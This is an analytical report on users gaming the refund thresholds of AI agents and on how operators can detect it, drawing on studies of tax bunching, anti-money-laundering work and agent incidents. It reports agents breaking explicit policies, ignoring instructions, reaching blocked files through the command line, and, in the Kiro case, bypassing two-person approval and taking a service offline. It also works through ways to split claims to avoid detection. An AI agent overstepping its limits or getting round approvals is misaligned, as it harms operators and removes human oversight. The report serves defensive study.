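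One post on X about JPMorgan Chase's error had 7.5 million views, according to CX Network's *JPMorgan Chase sues customers for fraud*, which takes the figure from another outlet. The bank fixed the error within days, locked accounts and left those involved with negative balances, owing the bank money. NBC Washington's *JPMorgan begins suing customers who allegedly stole thousands of dollars* reports that by October the bank was investigating thousands of possible cases and had begun suing. In the largest case described, someone had deposited a counterfeit cheque for $335,000, and the bank wanted $290,939 back from the account holder. Most of the cases under investigation involved far smaller amounts.

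*JPMorgan is going after even more customers who allegedly cashed in* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the bank had won its four federal lawsuits and recovered about $580,000 of the $660,000 it sought. The bank had also filed five lawsuits in state courts over smaller sums and sent more than 1,000 letters asking customers to repay.

The case shows how quickly a way of getting money out of an automated system can reach people who would never have looked for it, though it did not involve an autonomy threshold. Some of these people seem to have believed they would face no consequences. The publicity also alerted the bank, which could act within days. An operator would get no such warning if users shared a threshold in a private chat group.

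The bank had another advantage, because it found out a cheque was fake when it bounced, and it had the account holder's name on file. A false claim for a $190 refund still looks valid after the shop has paid it. Even if the shop later identified the claim as false, $190 would hardly justify a lawyer's letter.

### Employees who know the limit

Some of the shop's staff have to know the threshold, and others can work it out. A reviewer whose cases all involve $200 or more will soon notice the pattern. The reviewer might sell the number, or might just as easily mention to a customer that larger refunds "have to come to us", without meaning to help anyone cheat.

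The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know the threshold. If 50 employees know it and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%, assuming they act independently. Halving the number of employees who know would reduce that chance to about 40%. An operator can hide the rule from most staff, but it can't easily hide from reviewers which cases reach them.

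No published study seems to measure how often employees leak such limits. American tax preparers are a distant parallel, though the rules they explain to clients aren't secret. Chetty and colleagues found more bunching in areas where more people used a preparer, even among residents who did their own taxes. Preparers may have told clients about the rules, and those clients may have told others. Preparers may also simply have opened offices where refunds were already large.

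### Should the threshold be secret?

Keeping the threshold secret helps at first. It halves a dishonest user's expected gain from a single request in the example above, and combined with a large penalty, it can make false requests too risky to be worthwhile. It also makes users search for the limit, which takes time and triggers reviews that the operator may notice.

Keeping the threshold secret protects the shop only until someone reveals it, and then the protection fails for every request at once. A human clerk who hears the same explanation for $199 refund claims all week may become suspicious, but an agent with a fixed rule keeps paying. The people with the most to gain from knowing the threshold are also the most likely to learn it, while an honest customer who reports one broken lamp a year will probably never know why the refund took three days.

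The operator can limit the damage by changing the threshold. If the shop quietly lowered it to $150, requests from users still asking for $199 would go to review. Chetty and colleagues suggest that the stability of the tax credit's rules after 1996 may have helped knowledge of them spread. A shop can change its threshold more often than a legislature can easily change a tax schedule, because the shop only has to edit one number in its code.

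Lawyers have argued about this kind of secrecy for years, mostly over algorithms that score people for credit or parole. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that companies and governments overstate the danger that publishing the rules will help people evade them. In their view, disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the rule relies on something only loosely connected to what the decision-maker wants to know, people can easily change that thing, and they understand the rule well enough to know what to change. Many algorithms combine a large number of facts in complicated ways, which makes them hard to game even for someone who has read a description of them.

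A refund threshold meets all these conditions. The amount of a claim shows little about whether the claim is true, users can change the amount with a few keystrokes, and anyone can understand the rule. Cofone and Strandburg also point out that people can rarely falsify the data an algorithm uses, because someone else collects it. In a refund claim, however, much of the data comes from the claimant. Their argument, though made against secrecy in general, therefore supports keeping the refund threshold secret.

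Cofone and Strandburg argue that an organisation can usually disclose a good deal without inviting gaming. A shop could publish its return period and the evidence it requires, and tell customers that a person checks some claims, without revealing the amount that triggers a check. It could also design a rule that is harder to game. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds that organisations sometimes cite gaming to hide self-serving choices. For instance, a shop might not want customers to know that it slows down large claims in the hope that some people will give up.

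The law may also limit secrecy. European data-protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. It can't refuse simply by calling them a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority to assess, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

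This duty covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing a $150 refund may not be serious enough, and an agent that pays small claims and passes the rest to a human refuses very few by itself. An insurer whose agent rejects claims without human involvement is more likely to have to explain the rejections. It is less clear whether the explanation must include the exact amount at which a human takes over.

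## What has been observed with deployed AI agents

No published study appears to have measured bunching or structuring around an AI agent's threshold, though economists have done so for Spain's tax limit and Colombia's purchasing limits. We therefore don't know how many users game these thresholds or how much operators lose as a result.

An operator could measure this, since it knows its threshold and can log the amount of every request. But it has little reason to publish the result, because customers would learn where the limit is and how well staying under it has worked for others.

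Public records of AI incidents don't show how common it is for users to game autonomy thresholds. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched two collections totalling 3,754 records and kept 695 incidents in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. The reports rarely described approval requirements consistently, so Wang and colleagues could only sort the incidents into low and high autonomy. Such collections also depend on someone noticing a failure and publicising it. A shop may never find out that its agent has paid a false claim, so even if gaming were common, few cases would appear in these records.

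Researchers, insurers and banks have instead observed conditions that would make gaming easier. This evidence is all indirect, though some of it is much more relevant than the rest.

### False claims with generated evidence

A refund agent that relies on customers' photographs can be fooled by a convincing fake picture of damage, and image generators have made such pictures easy to produce. Insurers already face this problem. *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the British insurer stopped a record amount of claims fraud in 2025 as fraudsters increasingly used AI-generated images and documents. The record could reflect more fraud, better detection or both, and it doesn't measure how much fraud Aviva missed.

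Britain's national fraud-reporting agency also recorded a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports that identified AI as an enabler of the fraud, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI. Some of the increase may come from people getting better at recognising AI, or more inclined to suspect it. The figure also covers many kinds of fraud, most of which have nothing to do with refunds.

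This evidence is fairly close to threshold gaming because it concerns the kind of false claim that a user would keep below a limit, but it doesn't show that anyone chose an amount with a limit in mind. Pictures that are easy to make do make structuring more attractive, since each part of a split claim needs its own evidence. If a picture and a story took $2 worth of effort instead of $20, the thirteen requests needed to claim $600 under a $50 threshold would take $26 worth of effort in all. A low threshold would then do little to discourage structuring.

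An operator could respond by having its agent distrust photographs, but that would hurt honest customers. Durkin, the director of investigation at Woodgate & Clark, which investigates claims for insurers, worries that genuine footage is being dismissed as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). This is one specialist's concern rather than a measurement, but arithmetic supports it. Suppose 3% of claims are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the genuine ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag 27 false ones and about 48 genuine ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged claims would be genuine.

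### Agents that don't keep to their rules

Some users have got discounts from an agent by asking persistently. In 2025 Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system. The customers, nearly all Anthropic staff, talked it into handing out many discount codes, and it gave some items away. After a customer questioned the discounts, Claude announced that it would end them, but it resumed them within days.

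Project Vend is unusual because it involved real customers and real money. But the shop had no autonomy threshold, the sums were small, and the customers were colleagues who had every reason to play with the system. Claude has also improved a lot since then. The experiment shows that people will quickly test what an agent is willing to give them, at least when they have nothing to lose. It doesn't measure how often ordinary customers would do the same.

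Newer agents have similar weaknesses. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that persistent simulated customers got agents to break explicit policies. Two defences reduced the failure rate by only about 8% to 9% on average. That rate also counts legitimate requests left unfinished.

An agent can also break a rule without any pressure from a user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing files on people's computers. Most were coding agents, which write and run software. In 56 of the reports, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. In 28 reports, the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from, because the software had shortened the record of a long session. A better model wouldn't solve that problem,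 because the instruction would still be missing from its text.

This applies mainly to thresholds that operators write into an agent's instructions. Where code enforces the limit, a user could still convince the agent that a coat was torn, but that wouldn't raise the amount the agent can pay.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

Operators pass large requests to people because they expect them to refuse the bad ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people do this when an agent works for them. In August 2026, 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages,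 permanently deleting an old work timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Some participants approved or refused every action themselves. For others, an AI model allowed eight actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

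| How participants gave permission | Participants | Overreaching actions they were asked about | Share of those they approved | Share of all overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 238 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Decided on what a model escalated | 44 | 308 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 199 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The group with the model most closely resembles the human side of an autonomy threshold. The model escalated every overreaching action, so no escalation rule could have done better. People still approved almost half of those actions.

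The people who wrote rules mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant later asked, they usually agreed. Even for private information, where every action in the script went too far, 23 of the 35 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never do.

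The 66.8% may partly reflect selection, because participants who had chosen "never" for an action were not asked about it, and those who were asked may have been more permissive to begin with. But selection can't explain the whole difference, since the group that could set "never" rules still stopped about 20 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than the people who decided on everything, even counting the actions those rules blocked automatically. The gap with the people who had a model's help was smaller, at 14.5 points, and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

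Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so assignment in the full sample wasn't entirely random. Among the 94 people from the first, randomised recruitment, the rule-writers trailed those who decided on everything by 25 points, though only 16 of the 94 wrote rules. The experiment can't show why the rule-writers approved more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger.

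Participants who reviewed every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each. All three groups reported feeling in control, so reviewers' confidence is not a reliable sign that they are catching many problems.

This experiment is fairly direct evidence about human approval, but less direct evidence about threshold gaming. The participants supervised an assistant acting for them, with no real money at stake, and some of the overreaching actions were helpful. For instance, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they might reasonably have wanted. A shop's reviewer is instead judging a stranger's claim, with the order history available and perhaps some training. But a dishonest customer would be trying to deceive the reviewer, and nobody was trying to deceive the participants. The approval rates therefore aren't estimates of how many false refunds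 a shop's staff would let through.

Still, the result is consistent with the low detection rate that Dionne cites for insurance audits. Human reviewers miss some problems even when the right cases reach them.

### Approval prompts that people turn off

In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent acted under automatic approval, so nobody reviewed its requests. Some coding products have a setting for this, which users call "YOLO mode". People who turn it on accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One person turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

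In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command the agent wanted to run but not what it would do to the user's files, so the user didn't have enough information to make a decision. For example, a user who approves a request to run a routine-looking setup script also authorises whatever code is inside it.

These counts can't show how common the problem is, because people wrote the reports after finding something wrong, and most posted them on a website where programmers discuss software faults. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. We also don't know how many of the 80 people would have refused the harmful action if they had seen a prompt. The reports do show that some users respond to too many prompts by removing them, which is indirect but useful evidence for anyone setting a threshold.

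A shop could end up in the same position. Suppose it lowers its threshold from $200 to $50 to make gaming harder, and reviews rise from 40 to 200 a day. One employee working eight hours would then have less than two and a half minutes per case, down from twelve. The employee might start approving cases in bulk, or a manager might raise the threshold again to clear the backlog. A reviewer who sees only the claim and a photograph also faces much the same problem as someone reading an opaque command. Showing the reviewer the delivery record would help more than asking for another approval.

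An agent's permissions can also let it skip a review. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. Kiro bypassed the two-person approval that Amazon required for such changes and took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. No user was gaming a limit, but operators that attach permissions to roles, as AWS's sample refund rule does, should check what an agent can do when it acts under an employee's account.

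When review is poor, each check deters less, so an operator has to review a larger share of requests to discourage the same users. Poor review also changes what gaming would look like. In the hypothetical shop, a user who is caught loses an account worth $1,000. If reviewers catch a share *q* of false requests, a false request for $600 is worth 600 − *q* × 1,600 dollars on average. That exceeds the $199 available from a single claim under the threshold when *q* is below about one in four, so a dishonest user who could make only one claim would ask for $600. The shop would see no bunching below $200 and might wrongly conclude that its customers were honest.

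### Customers who send their own agents

Customers can also have software make requests for them, but banks and payment companies have mostly published forecasts about this. In September 2026 six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of private data, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They wrote that customers fear an agent may buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a fraudster. The customer is the victim in these scenarios, so the warning is only distantly related to customers who use agents to cheat a shop.

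The evidence in the same article is about how widely such agents are used. The British retailer John Lewis said that 2.5% of searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier. These figures don't show how often people use agents to claim refunds.

Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world* reports that most financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as purchases by agents grow. This too is a forecast, and Mastercard, as a payment company, has an interest in it. The publication also reports that only one in ten consumers is willing to let an agent complete a purchase alone, which suggests that few customers would yet trust one to pursue a refund. Dishonest customers may be less cautious, since they would be risking the shop's money.

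Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders at a banking conference said banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. This is opinion, but PayPal's suggestion to treat unusual speed as suspicious illustrates the difficulty, since such a control could flag an honest customer's agent along with a dishonest one.

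The best evidence that an agent might get around a limit without being told to comes from the coding reports. Zhong and colleagues found 77 in which a product restricted file access through its built-in tools but not through the general command line, so an agent blocked from a file by the tools could still reach it through the command line. Some of these reports only demonstrate the weakness, and coding agents work in a very different setting from customers' agents. But the reports suggest how a customer's agent might split a claim. If a user asked it to recover $600 and the shop's agent wouldn't pay that amount, it might try four requests for $150, even if the user had never heard of a threshold.

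RUSI's commentary describes a hypothetical small business that lets its AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use different bank details, and the agent pays. RUSI uses the example to ask who should bear the loss, but it also shows why an outsider would want to know the limit, since the agent could pay an invoice for £950 but not one for £1,050.

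Who bears the loss is unsettled in Britain. Customers can consent to payments in advance, so a bank could argue that the business authorised this one when it gave the agent permission to settle invoices. Separate rules entitle people and very small businesses to reimbursement when a fraudster tricks them into making a payment, but don't make clear whether tricking their software counts. If the bank's argument succeeded, the business would bear the losses on payments below the limit it had set.

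The six banks also want to discuss with policymakers a requirement to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction. This could make the behaviour easier to study. Without disclosure, an operator may be unable to tell whether four requests for $150 came from a person or from software, and so couldn't compare how the two respond to its threshold.

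## Detecting gaming from the distribution of amounts

An operator can look for gaming without knowing who or what made each request by checking whether the amounts in its records bunch around its threshold. As in the Spanish and Colombian studies, the operator must estimate the counterfactual distribution, which is how the amounts would be distributed if nobody reacted to the threshold.

In *Searching for Smurfs* ("smurfing" is another name for structuring), Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025) built a test of this kind for banks. Banks use secret thresholds to decide which transactions their staff should check for money laundering. These thresholds can leak, since bank employees have sometimes helped launderers. Bunching at a secret threshold would suggest that launderers have learned it. A shop could use the same test to check whether customers have discovered its agent's threshold.

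### How the test works

The test first converts each amount *t* to *z* = ln(*t*) − ln(*T*), where *T* is the threshold and ln is the natural logarithm. If the threshold is $200, a request for $200 has a *z* of 0, a request for $100 has a *z* of −0.69, and a request for $400 has a *z* of 0.69. Amounts of money tend to include many small values and a few very large ones. On a logarithmic scale they often come close to a bell curve, which is easier to fit.

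The test drops the largest and smallest 0.1% of amounts and sorts the rest into bins of equal width, with the threshold on the boundary between two bins. A standard formula sets the number of bins, which grows slowly with the amount of data. It gives only about 17 bins for 50,000 transactions, so each bin is wide. If amounts were as spread out as in the smaller of Jensen and colleagues' simulations, the bin just below a $200 threshold would run from about $100 to $200.

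The test then estimates the counterfactual distribution by fitting a polynomial, a smooth curve built from powers of *z*, to the bins away from the threshold and extending the curve across the bins near it. The bins left out of the fit should cover every amount that gaming could affect. Jensen and colleagues left out one bin below the threshold and one to three above it. For simplicity, they set the polynomial's highest power to half the number of bins.

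The test then measures how far the real data depart from the curve near the threshold:

*ζ* = Σ(*nᵢ* − *n̂ᵢ*) + Σ(*n̂ᵢ* − *nᵢ*)

Here *nᵢ* is the share of all transactions in bin *i*, and *n̂ᵢ* is the share the curve predicts. The first sum covers the left-out bins below the threshold, from *i* = *l* to −1, and gives the excess there. The second covers the left-out bins above it, from *i* = 0 to *u* − 1, and gives the shortage. So *l* and *u* set how far below and above the threshold the test checks for gaming, and *ζ* (zeta) is the excess plus the shortage.

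Suppose the curve predicts that 8% of refund requests will fall in the bin below $200 and 5% in the bins above it, but the actual shares are 8.6% and 4.7%. Then *ζ* is 0.6% + 0.3%, or 0.9%. This differs from the share of requests that are gamed because *ζ* includes both the requests added below the threshold and those removed from above it. If a user splits one $600 claim into four, *ζ* includes five changes, since one request disappears above the threshold and four appear below it.

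Chance alone can also push *ζ* above zero. To allow for this, the test draws a random sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculates *ζ*. It repeats this 10,000 times and finds the value that only 5% of the results fall below. If that value is above zero, the result counts as a detection of structuring.

### How much structuring the test can find

Jensen and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They generated sets of 50,000 and 250,000 transactions resembling two types that a Danish bank handles. They then removed 0.1% or 0.5% of the transactions, all from above the threshold, and replaced each with equal payments in the bin below, about two on average. The table gives *ζ* in percent, with the lower limit in parentheses.

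| Transactions | Bins left out above the threshold | No structuring | 0.1% structured | 0.5% structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | −0.06 (−0.32) | 0.19 (−0.06) | 1.20 (0.90) |
| 50,000 | 2 | −0.46 (−0.85) | −0.15 (−0.57) | 1.05 (0.61) |
| 250,000 | 1 | −0.02 (−0.17) | 0.26 (0.12) | 1.25 (1.08) |
| 250,000 | 2 | −0.02 (−0.23) | 0.30 (0.10) | 1.50 (1.29) |
| 250,000 | 3 | −0.05 (−0.48) | 0.27 (−0.10) | 1.88 (1.47) |

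With 250,000 transactions, the test detected structuring in two of the three settings when 0.1% of transactions were structured. With 50,000, it missed structuring at that rate and detected it only at 0.5%. Many shops have far less data. At the 0.5% rate, a shop with 5,000 refund requests a year would have only 25 gamed requests, and the test could easily miss them.

### A bank where the test found nothing

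The real data came from Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They covered about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another, all from 2019. The lower limit was below zero in every setting, so the test found no structuring. The result closest to a detection was for the more common type, with a *ζ* of 0.12% and a lower limit of −0.01%.

In 2020 or 2021 the bank switched off its threshold for the rarer type. If launderers had been keeping their payments just below the threshold, the amounts should have changed once it was gone. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month before the change with the same period a year later. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two periods in the share of transactions below any given amount. The *p*-value was 0.26, so a gap at least this large would turn up about 26% of the time even if nothing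 had changed. Periods longer than two months did show a difference, but they reached back into Denmark's Covid lockdown, and Jensen and colleagues attribute the difference to the lockdown rather than to launderers.

These results make it unlikely that launderers were putting a large share of payments just under the bank's thresholds. They are weaker evidence that the thresholds were still secret, because a few launderers could have known them without this showing in the data. Jensen and colleagues say the result raises confidence in the bank's controls but can't prove that they work.

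The test was probably also less sensitive on the real data than in the simulations. For the rarer type of transaction, one setting gave a *ζ* of −3.22%, far too low to be due to chance, so the curve evidently fitted badly. In the simulation, structuring 0.5% of transactions raised *ζ* by about 1.5 percentage points at the same setting. If the poor fit lowered the real figure by 3.22 points, launderers could have structured more than 1% of these transactions without the test detecting it. Resampling doesn't fix this, because it accounts for chance, not for a curve of the wrong shape.

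The check on the switched-off threshold was weaker still. At the 2019 rate, a month contains about 4,200 transactions of the rarer type. With two samples of that size, the largest gap between their distributions must reach about three percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Structuring 0.5% of transactions, as in the simulation, would produce a gap of only about half a point. Launderers who had learned the threshold may also have kept structuring transactions around it after it was switched off, since a bank has no reason to announce the change.

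These data cover two types of transaction at one bank, so they provide little evidence of how often users game AI agents. Launderers at Spar Nord also had less reason to bunch than users of a refund agent, because the bank did not flag every transaction above a threshold and its other rules could flag payments below one. An agent that on its own pays every approved claim under $200 gives users who know the limit a clearer target, so their bunching should be easier to detect.

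### Using the test on refunds

Refund amounts are unlikely to follow a smooth curve, because they depend on prices. Carril similarly found spikes in US federal contract amounts at multiples of $5,000 and $10,000. In a shop that sells many $199 items, a polynomial fit would make honest refunds look like bunching. Jensen and colleagues warn that their method may suit other data less well, and recommend that anyone using it run simulations based on their own data.

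A shop could replace the polynomial with its own sales records. If 3% of the items it sells cost between $180 and $199, about 3% of refund requests should fall in that range too, unless customers return those items unusually often. Refunds from before the shop introduced the agent would also be a useful comparison if staff reviewed all of them and prices haven't changed much.

The shop could also run the test at amounts that don't trigger anything, such as $100 and $300. If the excess below $100 is as large as the excess below $200, prices are probably the cause. Jensen and colleagues ran their test on the real data at both real and made-up thresholds, and got values of *ζ* from −1.40% to 0.29%. They used the made-up thresholds to protect the bank's secrets, but the results also show how much *ζ* can differ from zero where there is no threshold to avoid.

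### Moving the threshold

Better evidence comes from moving the threshold and checking whether the bunching moves with it. Carril could check this because the US government raised the limit for its simplified purchasing rules from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year. Contracts piled up just below $100,000 before the change and just below $150,000 afterwards. In 2011, there were large spikes at both amounts, perhaps because officials had already agreed the terms of some contracts or had not heard about the new limit.

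Federal budgets also changed between the years before and after the new limit, so Carril used contracts far from either limit to estimate how the numbers would have changed anyway. A shop that lowered its threshold in November would have a similar problem, since Christmas shopping would also change its refunds.

The shop can avoid this by keeping the threshold at $200 for a random half of users and lowering it to $150 for the rest. Both groups would see the same prices in the same season, so any difference in their requests beyond chance would come from the threshold. If requests bunch below $200 in one group and below $150 in the other, users are responding to the threshold. If both groups have the same spike at $199, prices are probably the cause.

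Suppose the shop receives 100,000 requests, split equally between the groups. Of these, 500 are gamed and would all be for $180 to $199 if the threshold stayed at $200. 3% of honest requests fall in the same range. The group with the $200 threshold would then make about 1,740 requests in that range, of which 250 are gamed. In the other group, gamed requests would move below $150, leaving about 1,490. Chance would typically change the difference between the groups by about 56 requests, so it would be very unlikely to produce a difference of 250. This assumes that requests are independent. If a few users make many of them, the shop should compare users instead.

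Users also need time to notice the change. In the first few weeks, an unusual number of false claims between $150 and $199 in the group with the lower threshold would be a sign that some users were still relying on the old limit. The test could fail if users in different groups share what they learn, or if one person has accounts in both. Assigning whole households to a group would reduce this problem. Honest customers in the lower group would also have to wait longer for refunds between $150 and $199.

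The number of requests can help show whether users are splitting them. If American officials had mainly been splitting large contracts to stay under $100,000, a higher limit should have led to fewer contracts, because officials would have had less need to split them. Carril found that the number near the limit rose instead. The bunching also looked almost the same among offices that had bought from a given company only once in the year, which is further evidence against splitting. In the shop's experiment, structuring would tend to produce more requests from the group with the lower threshold. But some honest customers in that group might give up rather than wait, which would hide part of the increase.

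### Why bunching doesn't identify anyone

Even a clear result shows only that some users are responding to the threshold, not which ones. Suppose the limit is $200 for everyone again, and the shop flags all requests between $180 and $199. It would catch all 500 gamed requests, but it would also flag 2,985 (3%) of the 99,500 honest ones. Only 500 of the 3,485 flags, or about one in seven, would be correct.

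The range is still informative, since a random request has only a 1 in 200 chance of being gamed. It makes more sense for the shop to send flagged requests to a human than to refuse them all and close the accounts, which would punish about six honest customers for each dishonest one. The reviews would cost about $21,000 at $6 each, while the gamed requests are worth about $95,000. However, reviewing everything from $180 upwards is the same as lowering the threshold to $180, and users who noticed would start asking for $179.

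The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treated the pattern as proof when it seized money from bank accounts mainly because of patterns in cash transactions, such as repeated deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the IRS's watchdog, examined a random sample of these cases from 2012 to 2014. In 278 cases, the auditors could tell whether the money had an illegal source or was involved in some other crime, and in 252 of those (91%) they found no sign of either. Most of the owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

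The pattern was a much better sign that someone was avoiding the threshold. TIGTA obtained records of interviews with 229 owners, and 166 had admitted to deliberately keeping transactions under $10,000. That is illegal even if the money was earned legally, but some people did it to avoid bank fees or paperwork. Another 54 gave explanations that TIGTA considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that limited their cash transactions. In most of these cases, TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had tried to check the explanation. These figures come from cases that investigators had chosen to pursue, so they can't show how many ordinary customers with transactions near $10,000 are structuring.

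The IRS largely stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring in October 2014. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued with four bank regulators on 9 October, says that American banks need not report transactions at or near $10,000 as suspicious if nothing else suggests that the customer is evading the reporting rules. A bank must file a report only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed the transactions to avoid reporting, and they total at least $5,000.

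The guidance explains existing law without relaxing it. Banks must still try to detect structuring, which can involve any amount and stretch over several days and several banks. When FinCEN (2025) announced the guidance, it quoted a Treasury official who wanted useful reports instead of ones "overwhelming the system with noise". In September 2026 the Treasury was considering raising the limit itself, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

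A shop could likewise treat a $195 claim as a reason to look at the courier's delivery photograph, but not as enough to refuse the refund. Without other evidence, the shop can't distinguish a false claim from a genuine one for a $195 coat, or from a slightly larger claim that an honest customer trimmed to $195.

### How users can avoid detection

Users can avoid all these tests by asking for amounts well below the threshold. Jensen and colleagues assume that launderers want to stay close to the threshold because smaller payments mean more payments, which take more effort. They did not test this assumption, and it may not hold for users of AI agents.

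A user who wants $600 and can divide the claim freely can avoid a flag on requests from $180 to $199 by making four requests for $150. Those requests would still add to the excess in the wide bin from $100 to $200. To keep every request below $100, the user needs at least seven. If each request takes $20 worth of effort, avoiding the wide bin as well adds $60, raising the total from $80 to $140. If image generators and the user's own software reduce the effort to $2 per request, it adds $6.

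Avoiding detection costs more for a user who can make only one claim. A user who asks for $120 instead of $199 gives up $79, even if the evidence is easy to fake. If all 500 gamed requests in the example fell from about $190 to $120, the shop would lose $60,000 instead of $95,000, even if it never identified anyone.

Spreading out the amounts also distorts the estimated counterfactual distribution. If gamed requests range from $20 to $180, many fall in the bins used to fit the test's curve. They then raise the estimate of normal requests, and much of the measured excess disappears. A shortage above the threshold may remain if users would otherwise have made larger requests, but not if they invented claims only because the agent made it easy. Honest customers who give up on large refunds would also cause a shortage, so a shortage alone doesn't establish gaming.

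The experiment with two thresholds has a similar weakness. Lowering the limit from $200 to $150 would not affect someone who never asks for more than $120. Such a user can still collect $600 by making seven requests for about $86 each, and none of those amounts looks unusual. The shop could try a much lower limit for a small group of users, but its staff would have to review many more honest requests.

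## Adding up split requests across time and accounts

A system can detect that seven requests for $86 add up to about $600 only if it records what each user has already received. Chip cards and the terminals that read them keep two simple records of this kind.

A card terminal can approve small payments without contacting the bank that issued the card. Payments at or above a floor limit normally go to the bank for a decision, much as a refund agent escalates large requests. A customer could avoid this by splitting one purchase into two payments, each below the limit. EMVCo's *EMV Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems Book 3* (2022), part of the technical standard for chip cards, allows a terminal to keep a log of approved payments "to prevent split sales". The terminal adds the current amount to the card's most recent payment in the log and compares the sum with the floor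 limit.

With a floor limit of $200, the log would catch a customer who makes two payments of $150, because they add up to $300. It would miss seven payments of $86, because the terminal adds only the latest logged payment to the current one, and the sum never exceeds $172. Each terminal also keeps its own log, so a customer can start again at another shop.

The card numbers its payments and stores the number of the last one that went online, so the terminal can work out how many offline payments the customer has made in a row. If the bank allows three, the fourth should go online. A terminal without a connection may go on approving payments until the count passes a second, higher limit. A successful online payment restarts the count, but changing shops doesn't, because the card stores the numbers. If the terminal can't read the count, it has to treat both limits as exceeded.

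A shop could use a similar count for refunds and send every fourth one to a human. The user who falsely reported four broken chairs would then collect $450 before a human reviewed a request. A user who knew the rule would ask for $199 each time and collect $597, since a count doesn't limit the amounts.

### A running total for each user

A cumulative limit is stricter. Suppose the shop keeps its $200 threshold and also escalates any request that brings a user's refunds over the past 30 days to $200 or more. The agent refunds the first $150 chair. The second chair would bring the total to $300, so that request goes to a human, who can look at both claims together. If a user asks for $86 at a time, the third request goes to a human.

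The shop should count the 30 days back from each request. If the total restarted on the first of every month, a user could claim $150 on 31 January and another $150 the next day. The window should also be longer than the return period, or a user could report one chair right away and another just before the period ends. The shop could instead add up the refunds for each order, however far apart they are. This would catch four chairs from one order and would rarely affect an honest customer who places many orders, but a user could get around it by buying the chairs separately.

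Cumulative limits also make it harder to find the threshold by trial and error. If a cautious user asks for $50, $100 and then $150, the third request would go to review, and the user wouldn't know whether the amount or the total was the cause. But a patient user can still collect $199 every 30 days, or about $2,400 a year. Users who learn the limit may also keep their totals just below it, so an operator should check for bunching in 30-day totals as well as in single amounts.

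### What a new account costs

Each account has its own running total, and one person can have several accounts. If the user buys and reports each chair through a different account, every total is $150 and the agent pays all four.

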